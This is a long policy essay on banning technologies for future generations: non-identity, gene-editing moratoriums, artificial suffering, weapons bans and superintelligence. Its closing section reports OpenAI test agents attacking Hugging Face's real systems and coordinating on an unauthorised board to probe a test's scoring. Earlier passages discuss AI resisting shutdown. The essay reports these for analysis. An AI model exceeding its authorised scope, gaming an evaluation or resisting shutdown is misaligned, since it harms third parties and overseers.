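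The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle to a common intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody who exists or will exist. Anyone who condemns the fast rollout for its effects on people a century from now has to give up that intuition or explain in another way why the rollout is wrong.

Extinction raises the same difficulty. It would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but on the view that only harm to somebody can be wrong, the people who would have been born later are not additional victims, because they never exist. Parfit thought the loss of those later lives would be immense. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought the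 difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the war that kills everybody prevents all later lives.

### Can an act be wrong if it harms nobody in particular?

One response is to judge outcomes without asking whom they are bad for. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they have a lower quality of life. By this principle, the fast rollout is worse even if it harms no particular person. The principle doesn't apply to extinction, because fewer people would live if humanity died out.

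Philosophers who count extinction as a loss often do so by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. On that view, the end of humanity would remove 600 to 800 million points from this one country in a single year, and the human race might otherwise have lasted for many thousands of centuries. But the same method ranks a billion people with lives barely worth living, at one point each, above ten million people at 80, because 1,000 million is more than 800 million. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that at least some impersonal theories lead directly to it.

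A narrower answer is that an act can violate a person's rights even if that person would not have been born without it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because they signed a contract to sell him into slavery. The boy's life may still be worth living, but his parents have plainly wronged him.

An appeal to the rights of future people fits a lasting loss of self-government very well. Suppose one generation hands control to an AI system, or to a dictatorship that uses one, and later generations cannot remove it. The descendants may be well fed and glad to be alive, and they might never have existed without the handover. They could still say that it violated their right to take part in governing themselves. Some might be happy to waive that right, but nobody can ask them beforehand. The appeal to rights does not cover extinction, since a person who never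 exists has no rights, and Jonas agreed that nobody has a right to be born.

Jonas held that the duty is to humanity, not to future individuals. A university outlasts its students, and burning down its library damages it no matter who would have enrolled next. If humanity is similar, extinction destroys it and a permanent loss of self-government cripples it, no matter who would have been born. Jonas based this duty on nature. According to *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, he took the purposiveness of living things as an absolute preference for being over non-being. That step is doubtful, because living things can strive to survive without it following that people ought to keep their species going. But someone who rejects his view of nature may still want science, music and families to continue after her death, and may think it wrong to risk ending them.

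Suppose AI companions became so agreeable that people stopped having children and humanity died out peacefully over a century. If only harm to particular people counts, this is not necessarily wrong. Jonas would call it a disaster, as would someone who judges outcomes by total wellbeing.

The case for banning superintelligence to prevent extinction can rest on the deaths of people already alive. Counting future generations as well mainly lowers the risk a person will accept, because it makes extinction far worse. But anyone who counts future people should also count the benefits they would lose under a ban.

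### Heritable gene editing

Lawmakers have banned one technology partly for the sake of people not yet born. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on biomedicine that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, permits changes to the human genome only for medical purposes and only if they are not meant to alter the genomes of descendants. About thirty states have ratified it. Britain and Germany never joined, but their own laws forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Each year the US Congress puts a clause in the budget that stops the drug regulator from considering applications to do so.

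In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A Chinese court later sent him to prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Paul Berg, who had led the call to pause gene splicing in 1974, was among them. They proposed allowing no clinical use for a fixed period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally and found broad agreement among its people.

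In May 2025, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) and two other bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, has members that sell gene therapies. The three bodies argued that editing has not been shown to be safe, that it has few uses as other treatments improve, and that there is no ethical consensus on it. Their statement has no legal force, as BioNews points out. They repeated it that November, after what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) describes as commercial efforts to normalise the practice.

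The worry about safety has a basis. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) list as risks mosaicism, in which only some of a child's cells carry the edit, and unintended changes that later generations could inherit. In June 2026, ISCT highlighted a Chemical & Engineering News report that base editing, a newer technique that changes single letters of DNA, had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others.

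Non-identity is less of a problem for embryo editing than for AI policy. A doctor who edits an embryo changes something that already exists, so a botched edit can harm the child that embryo becomes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has objected that clinics would in practice edit several embryos and implant the best one, and that choice would again affect who is born. Even so, harm from an edit would be far easier to trace to an act than harm from a change in a whole economy.

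### Does it matter that the unborn cannot consent?

Opponents of heritable editing often argue that the child cannot consent to it. The standard answer is that nobody consents to their genes. Every child is born with several dozen new mutations that no one chose, and parents consent to surgery on their babies' behalf. Since 2015, British law has also allowed doctors, under licence, to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's. These cell structures carry a little DNA of their own, and a daughter can pass the donor's DNA on to her children without their consent.

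That answer is right that lack of consent cannot make editing wrong if it does not make conception wrong. But parents are supposed to decide in their child's interest, so we can still ask whether a guardian who cared only about the child would accept the risk. Such a guardian might accept an edit if it were the only way to prevent a fatal disease. She would have refused He Jiankui's experiment, because doctors could already stop the twins' father from passing on his HIV by washing his sperm.

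The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection: a genetically edited person has to live with another person's design and can never respond to the designer as an equal. Nobody designs natural mutations, so nobody holds that kind of power over an ordinary child. The objection seems exaggerated for an edit that removes a disease, but it is more persuasive when a generation builds a government its descendants cannot change.

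People not yet born can consent to neither superintelligence nor a ban on it, so their lack of consent alone favours neither side. Asking what a guardian would accept on their behalf is more useful. A guardian would probably refuse a policy that might take away her ward's say in how society is run, unless the alternative were much worse.

The gene-editing precedent therefore applies in part to superintelligence. Both would impose lasting changes on people who cannot refuse, before anyone has shown that the changes are safe. Superintelligence is worse in one respect, because an edit starts in a single family and spreads slowly, which gives doctors generations to notice a mistake. However, society gives up little by waiting on gene editing, since most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing embryos, whereas promoters of superintelligence promise cures that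 nobody can yet obtain in other ways. The calls of 2019 and 2025 were also for fixed-length moratoriums, so they do not support a permanent ban.

### Future generations in law

International law refers to future generations more often than it binds anyone to protect them. In its 1996 Advisory Opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice wrote that the environment represents the health of human beings, "including generations unborn", and that radiation could cause genetic defects in people not yet born. The court took this into account and found that using the weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one did not treat future people as having rights.

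*Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023), written by experts, is the most ambitious text. Under its principles, a state commits a violation if it develops or uses AI that threatens the full enjoyment of future people's rights. The same rule covers weapons of mass destruction and some reproductive technologies. The principles also require states to regulate, "and where appropriate prohibit", research that poses a foreseeable and substantial risk to those rights. The burden of proof always lies with whoever wants to go ahead, and it grows with the scale of the threat and how hard it would be to reverse.

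A court that applied the Principles might well stop the development of superintelligence, but no court has to apply them. Ararteko's *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights* classes the Principles as soft law, which can guide judges and legislators without binding them. Maastricht University calls the Principles an expert opinion and counts more than 75 endorsements from organisations and individuals.

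Governments adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* at a summit in New York in 2024. It is not binding, and it mostly concerns the needs and interests of future generations rather than their rights.

Both texts define future generations as those who do not yet exist and will inherit the Earth. People who are never born because humanity dies out inherit nothing, so the definitions exclude them. The drafters were thinking mainly of pollution and debt, and their wording fits a lasting loss of self-government much better than extinction.

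Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention is legally binding, but only on the states that ratified it, and national constitutions bind only their own governments. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of the country's climate law because it left most emissions cuts until after 2030, which threatened the future freedom of the young people who had sued. Germany's constitution also requires the state to protect the environment for future generations, but the court did not give the unborn a right to sue. Claimants in a similar case about AI would probably also have to be living people.

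### Minds that people might create

AI systems themselves might also be future victims of AI research. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. Companies can copy software cheaply, so conscious machines could one day outnumber people. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness or suffering. He wants governments to fund research into artificial suffering in the meantime, and would end the ban early or extend it depending on the findings.

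He lists four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own.
3. It has states that it wants to end, such as frustrated preferences.
4. It cannot experience those states as mere representations in its own processing, and so cannot step back from them.

If engineers could reliably block any one of these four conditions, a system could not suffer. Metzinger suggests, for example, building machines that recognise their self-model as a model and do not identify with it. But all four conditions depend on his theory of the self. If an animal with no sense of self can feel pain, as some people think, engineers who blocked only the second condition might still build machines that suffer. Metzinger also sees a problem with his proposal, since the research needed to understand artificial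 suffering might be the first to produce it.

The non-identity problem causes little difficulty in the worst cases. A machine that experienced only misery would have a life worse than not existing, so by Parfit's test its creators would have harmed it. A machine with both good and bad experiences is harder to judge. Metzinger gives preventing suffering priority over increasing happiness, but a classical utilitarian would not. In line with the utilitarian view, a comment on *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience* objects that a long moratorium could make people averse to creating new life in general, including by settling space. But many people believe that it is wrong to create a miserable being and not wrong to leave a happy one uncreated, so they would not count this effect against a moratorium.

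### Responses to Metzinger

Some researchers have supported the proposal. In *Conscious AI is Artificial Slavery*, Edelman (2026) calls for a moratorium at least until scientists understand what consciousness and feeling require. He compares this with the review boards that oversee university experiments on animals, but he doubts those boards work well and expects companies, armies and rogue states to evade any similar system.

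*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument unsound as it stands because it commits a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing an AI system is. The objection has some force, since Metzinger admits that scientists know suffering only from living creatures. This limited evidence is a reason to doubt that machines can suffer, but it does not rule out the possibility.

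Most later proposals stop short of a ban. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, see little reason to think existing systems are conscious, but think people may soon be able to build conscious ones. They ask research organisations to commit publicly to five principles on the aims, methods and communication of their research. They also worry that people might neglect human welfare to protect machines that feel nothing. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "design policy of the excluded middle", under which companies would mass-produce only systems whose status experts agree on. The paper treats a temporary moratorium as a more controversial option.

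Erik Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes that engineers build AI to which no theory of consciousness could plausibly apply. He bases the idea on a lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for every possible input. Most theories tie consciousness to a system's internal processes, and a lookup table has almost none. However, a table that behaved intelligently would be astronomically large, so it is unclear how closely a useful system could resemble one. Hoel also hopes that an AI system that knew it was not conscious would have no selfish reason to resist being switched off. That may remove one motive, but a system that feels nothing may still need to keep running to reach its goals.

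A ban on creating artificial suffering might also be too narrow. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they never had any experiences. If so, people could mistreat AI systems without making them suffer, and the ban would not prevent this.

### The comparison with embryo research

Legislators have restricted research before without agreeing on when a being acquires moral status. British law forbids scientists to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. At about 14 days, the first trace of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins, but its nervous system has not begun to form. The committee wanted a cautious limit that was easy to check and still allowed useful research, and it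 did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on the fifteenth day.

Metzinger would draw the line at any artificial system with a conscious self, however rudimentary. This limit is similar in its caution to the 14-day rule for embryo research, but it is harder to enforce because an inspector can count days and has no way to detect a conscious self. Embryos also develop in a known order, so scientists can be confident that a ten-day embryo feels nothing. AI systems do not pass through fixed stages, and one that lacks a feature of the human brain might be conscious in some other way. Embryo research now has a similar problem, because scientists can use stem cells to build embryo-like structures that do not follow the normal timetable, and the 14-day rule was not written for them.

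### Which systems would the ban cover?

A ban on research that "knowingly risks" artificial consciousness could cover almost nothing or almost everything, depending on whose view of consciousness is applied. Butlin and Lappas report that the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness requires life. A company that agreed with him could build any AI system without knowingly risking consciousness. Butlin and Lappas also report that the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested a chance of 25% or more that successors to language models will be conscious within a decade. On his estimate, every leading AI company may already be taking that risk. Hoel points to recent modelling that combines many theories into one probability, which ranges from 1% to 80% depending on the assumptions.

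Legislators could forbid particular features instead. The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad suggest in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that prohibitions could target the main indicators of consciousness. They think that prohibiting well-chosen indicators might provide most of the benefits of a moratorium and keep many of the gains from AI. They concede that a global ban is "perhaps unrealistic".

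But some indicators are also useful. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a 2026 post that recommends measures other than a ban, lists a body and the ability to keep learning after training among the indicators. A household robot might need both. A ban would also give developers a reason to hide a forbidden feature or redesign it to fall outside the legal definition, which would make a machine that suffered harder to recognise.

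A ban on deliberate attempts to build a conscious machine would be much easier to apply, because researchers usually state their aims when they seek funding. It would also sacrifice little, unless consciousness turns out to make machines more capable, as some researchers hope. But Butlin and Lappas think the organisations training the largest models are the most likely to create a conscious system, and that they may do so without trying. A ban on deliberate attempts would not apply to them.

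## Systems that escape human control or judgement

Governments have banned several weapons because nobody could control whom they would hurt. Campaigners cite these bans when arguing against both autonomous weapons and superintelligence. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon lets software choose the target but still decides when and where to launch it, whereas the builders of a superintelligence might lose all power to make decisions.

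### The two tests of weapons law

To decide whether a weapon is lawful, lawyers ask whether its effects are indiscriminate and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Being deadly does not by itself make a weapon unlawful, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers.

A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects to one. Late in the Second World War, Japan released about 9,000 balloons carrying bombs and let the wind take them to North America. The only people they are known to have killed were a pregnant woman and five children on a picnic in Oregon.

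The test of unnecessary suffering protects soldiers from weapons that do more harm than is unavoidable in achieving their military purpose. One treaty, for example, bans weapons designed to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Glass fragments disable a soldier no better than steel ones but make surgery harder.

Even a weapon that passes both tests can be misused. The Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel explain in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* that an attacker must also weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage, and that this judgement depends on context.

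### Biological weapons

Contagious diseases are clearly indiscriminate weapons. An army that infected its enemy would probably infect nearby civilians too, and the disease could spread back to its own troops. When President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, he said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, describes their use in its preamble as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" and forbids its parties to develop, make or stockpile them.

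Repugnance alone is a weak ground for a ban, since many people once felt it about dissecting corpses. Nixon's reason is better because scientists can check it, but it fits some biological weapons better than others. Anthrax, which the convention also covers, rarely spreads from person to person, but its effects are still hard to limit because its spores survive in soil for decades. British scientists tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990.

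The United States also had self-interested motives. It already had nuclear weapons, and its officials worried that poorer countries could make biological weapons cheaply. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty, which is evidence about how well the treaty was enforced but doesn't show that anyone had learned to direct an epidemic.

The ban on biological weapons is a precedent for banning a technology because its users cannot control its effects after release. The Biological Weapons Convention still lets laboratories keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as developing vaccines. The Statement on Superintelligence makes no exception for peaceful purposes, because its signatories fear the system itself, whatever its builders want it for.

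### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in battle. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets states add rules on particular weapons. The danger was near, since a Chinese company had offered such a laser for sale earlier that year.

The ground for the ban was unnecessary suffering. A soldier may shoot an enemy dead but may not blind him. The usual explanation is that a soldier who cannot see for ten minutes is already out of the fight, so blindness for the remaining fifty years of his life adds nothing to the military result. Death is also permanent, but nobody can make a bullet that reliably stops a soldier without risking his life.

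Armies gave up little under the protocol banning blinding laser weapons. They kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these lasers cause by accident. The ban shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it has had any victims, but not that they will do so when they badly want the weapon.

### Landmines, and the countries that took them back

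The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Either a soldier or a child can set off such a mine, and it may lie in the ground for decades after the war has ended. The treaty still allows a soldier to watch a path and set off a similar explosive by hand, so its definition depends on whether a person chooses the moment of attack. It also allows mines designed to go off under vehicles, although a school bus can trigger some of those.

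Supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines argued that armies could manage without them. A 1996 study of 26 conflicts by the International Committee of the Red Cross found little evidence that the mines had decided any of them. More than 160 states joined the treaty banning the mines, though Russia, China and the United States never did.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed that calculation for five countries that border Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the war ends.

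These governments argued that the danger of invasion had grown and that mines would help them resist it, and they promised to use the mines responsibly. None claimed that mines could now recognise children. The ground for the ban still held, but they no longer thought it outweighed the military value of the mines. The treaty had been easier to justify when that value seemed small.

No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, probably in part because an epidemic is a poor defence against invasion. It would infect the defenders as well, whereas an army that maps its own minefields can mostly keep its soldiers out of them. A ban is easier to sustain when losing control of the weapon would also harm its users. Autonomous weapons are more like mines, because a commander can expect them to kill mainly on the enemy's side.

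### Can a commander predict what an autonomous weapon will hit?

The argument from unpredictability rests on a commander's legal duty to judge, before an attack, whether the target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Without this information, a commander cannot properly make either judgement.

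Some of the uncertainty comes from the software, since engineers often cannot explain why a trained model classified an image as it did. The rest comes from where the system is used, because the same error rate leads to more attacks on civilians where more civilians are present. Suppose a drone recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. In open country with 20 fighters and 20 civilians, it will attack nearly all the fighters and, on average, 0.2 civilians. In a town with 20 fighters and 2,000 civilians, it will attack about 20 of each.

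These numbers are invented, and real error rates would also change with the weather, the enemy's disguises and the age of the training data. The example shows that an autonomous weapon may be acceptable in one place and indiscriminate in another, whereas an anti-personnel mine explodes under anyone who steps on it. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to limit where and for how long armies use autonomous weapons. It justifies an outright ban only on systems whose effects nobody can predict well enough anywhere.

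Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replied that critics should compare machines with real soldiers. Soldiers shoot too early because they are afraid, and some take revenge. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating non-combatants. A robot has no life to protect, so it could wait for more evidence about its target before firing. It could also record what it and nearby soldiers did. If soldiers in the town described above mistook 3% of civilians for fighters, they would attack 60 civilians, three times as many as the drone. Arkin preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban, so that researchers could find out whether machines can do better.

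Human control does not guarantee restraint. WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones, and that people still control such drones remotely. Autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes per attack, but they could still kill more civilians if attacks became more frequent. Castel and Castel worry that governments will find war too easy when they risk only machines. If civilian deaths per attack halved but the number of attacks tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

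Arkin's argument also assumes that armies would program their weapons to be careful, but the software that lets a robot hold fire when in doubt also lets its owner lower the threshold for shooting. Even so, his reply shows that the argument from unpredictability depends on how well the machines work, which engineers may improve.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks a wedding because its software mistook celebratory gunfire for an ambush. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed in such a case. The programmers had warned the army that the system would sometimes make mistakes. The commander did not choose the wedding and could not have foreseen the attack. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer a penalty or regret anything.

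The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR, in the WUWM report, that the commander remains accountable because "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." This only partly answers Sparrow. A commander who releases a weapon he cannot predict is reckless, but prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant intended a war crime, or at least knew the risk. A commander who relied on a system that had passed its tests would have a good defence.

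The same accountability gap exists without autonomous weapons. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it judged that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. Autonomous weapons would probably make deaths for which nobody is prosecuted more common. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring states to pay for any harm their weapons cause, regardless of fault, and to name an officer who must approve each use. The accountability argument therefore supports stricter rules better than it supports a ban.

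### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, objected to autonomous weapons for reasons that better engineering would not address. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he called for national moratoriums on them. He argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because machines have no morality and cannot die, and that a human being should at least consider whether another person must die. He later argued that a machine which kills people because they match a pattern treats them as objects and violates their dignity.

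In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the American philosopher Peter Asaro compared killing in war with a criminal trial. He argued that a court that let software convict defendants would deny them justice even if the software made fewer mistakes than judges, because a person has to consider the evidence and be willing to answer for the verdict. He thought the law of war likewise requires human judgement before anyone is killed. Civilian law has related limits on decisions a computer makes alone.

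Critics reply that bombing is no more respectful of dignity. A gunner who fires a shell from twenty kilometres away may know nothing about the person it kills, including whether that person deserves to die. A defender of Heyns can answer that a person at least decided to fire, but somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. The difference is therefore in how much that person knew about the target. A pilot who has watched one house for an hour knows a good deal, but an artillery officer who shells a whole hillside may know less than a commander who sets a drone to attack only tanks.

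The critics are right that dignity does not separate all autonomous weapons from all ordinary ones, but the dignity argument has more force against machines that pick out individual people by their faces, clothes or movements. Their software applies a general description to a particular person, and nobody considers whether he is an exception, for example because he is trying to surrender. It is hard to settle whether this wrongs him more than an unseen shell would, and a civilian might reasonably prefer whichever weapon was less likely to kill her.

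### Which precedent fits?

Like the ban on blinding lasers, the campaign against autonomous weapons began before the weapons were common. But the laser ban was based on the suffering the weapon causes soldiers, and that ground does not apply to autonomous weapons. An autonomous drone can carry the same explosive as a piloted one and cause the same wounds.

Landmines are a closer match for autonomous weapons, because in both a sensor triggers the attack and nobody confirms the target. But better software might distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a drone's battery runs out within hours. Engineers can therefore reduce the dangers that justified the mine ban, which they cannot do for an old mine buried in a field.

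The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer noticed this weakness in 2019 and advised campaigners to put dignity first, because the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers may fail as the technology improves. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), they compared the campaign with earlier ones on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that campaigners could not simply copy those successes. People can photograph and recognise a mine, but autonomy is a function that armies can add to many weapons, sometimes through a software update. They recommended a general duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

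Their advice leaves campaigners with an awkward choice between two grounds for a ban. Earlier bans provide strong precedents for objecting to unpredictability, but engineers may overcome that problem. The objection based on dignity would remain however good the machines became, though dignity has not been the main ground of earlier weapons bans. Hinds relies on dignity when she says that better technology cannot fix the problem of algorithms making life-and-death decisions.

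The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. The restrictions in its 2021 position include limits on the types of target, on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and on its use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Under this proposal, navies could keep the guns that many warships already carry to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

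The proposal to ban only autonomous weapons that target people follows the mine treaty, which bans mines triggered by people but allows those meant for vehicles. Unpredictability explains this distinction better than dignity does. Tanks are easier to recognise than fighters, and civilians rarely drive them, but a drone that attacks tanks still kills the crews inside. The proposal is therefore easier to defend than a ban on all autonomous weapons, but inspectors may struggle to tell whether a drone that targets vehicles could also target people after a software change.

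### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Castel and Castel report that in 2015 most delegations already agreed that matters of life and death should not be left to machines. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules at the 2021 review conference, and that 40 countries favoured a new law.

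Support had grown by the time the next conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In September, a group of government experts adopted a report that set out elements of a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report significantly watered down, though the ICRC had considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", a word that also covers agreements without legal force.

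Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference begin negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The United States offered five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported (International Business Times UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*).

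Accounts differ on France and Germany. International Business Times UK lists both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

Delegates at UN talks on "killer robots" reached a compromise on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the expert group will "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. That recommendation will also need consensus. The conference president called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a delay.

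In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons to negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this for landmines after talks under that convention produced only limited restrictions. A treaty among willing states could create a norm and bind its members, but the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons might stay out, as the largest military powers did with the landmine treaty.

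Governments in Geneva disagreed partly about the grounds for banning autonomous weapons. Some made the serious argument that the existing law of war is enough, because a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is already unlawful. The ICRC answers that armies need common limits before they deploy these weapons, because a general rule leaves each army to judge its own weapons. But the main obstacle was probably military value, since governments agreed to ban blinding lasers under the same consensus rule when few armies wanted them.

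It may also be too late for a preventive ban. The ICRC says autonomous weapons are already a reality, while International Business Times UK cites experts who say there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. They disagree partly over definitions, since a missile-defence gun selects and attacks targets but isn't meant to kill people. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make. If she is right, armed groups that sign no treaties will have them too, which strengthens the case for controlling these weapons but means a ban would protect people less.

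### Is superintelligence an agent or an instrument?

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence and then persuade other states to join the ban. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he compares the threat with nuclear war but calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent". He argues that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could make itself more capable, copy itself and resist being switched off.

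An agent in this sense chooses steps towards a goal and changes them when they fail. It need not be conscious or feel desire. Systems can be agents to different degrees, and some existing weapons are partly agents.

| System | What determines whom it harms once in use? | How would it respond to people trying to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | The target its operators set | It would not respond |
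| Anti-personnel mine | Whoever steps on it | It would not respond |
| Contagious bacterium | Contact between people, and their immunity | It might evolve resistance to drugs |
| Autonomous weapon | Its software, within limits its operators set | It might evade defences, if programmed to |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | Its own plans | It might anticipate and defeat them |

Biological weapons are a better precedent than nuclear ones. A bacterium replicates and can evolve to become harder to kill, so it shares two of Browne's three features in a limited form, but it cannot work out what doctors will try next. If uncontrollable spread is reason enough not to release something, the case is stronger when that thing could also plan against its creators. On this point, the difference between agents and instruments strengthens the argument for a ban.

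But an agent can still be controllable. A guide dog is an agent, and its owner can rely on it because it responds to training. A well-trained AI system might even be safer than an instrument in some ways because, unlike a bomb, it could refuse an order to commit a massacre. The precedent's relevance depends on whether people can still correct or stop the system. Browne says there is no technical means in sight of controlling systems more intelligent than people. Many leading researchers agree, but AI companies are assuming that somebody will find one.

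He contrasts this with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. They could make that calculation because they understood the physics of the reaction. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a superintelligence would behave, which makes it harder both to dismiss the danger and to establish that control is impossible.

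Whether a technology can be controlled also affects whether governments want it. States keep nuclear weapons because their leaders can decide when to use them, and a weapon that chose its own targets would be useless as a deterrent. Browne concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. This would make superintelligence easier to ban than nuclear weapons, provided that governments accepted that nobody could control it. A government that expected to control its own superintelligence would see it as a very powerful tool and have a strong reason to build it first.

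In 1972 governments had no such disagreement about plague, because they had seen from centuries of epidemics that nobody can direct a contagious disease. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have to show the same of a system that does not exist yet, so evidence from existing AI systems matters more to this ground for a ban than any comparison with weapons.

The tests for banning weapons do not transfer directly to AI, because they apply to people who intend an attack, and an AI company intends none. Biological weapons do offer a narrower principle, that nobody should release something whose grave effects they cannot direct or limit. That principle applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence would have such effects.

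### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is some of the best available evidence of AI systems escaping human control. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, and agents from the test attacked Hugging Face's real systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

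METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

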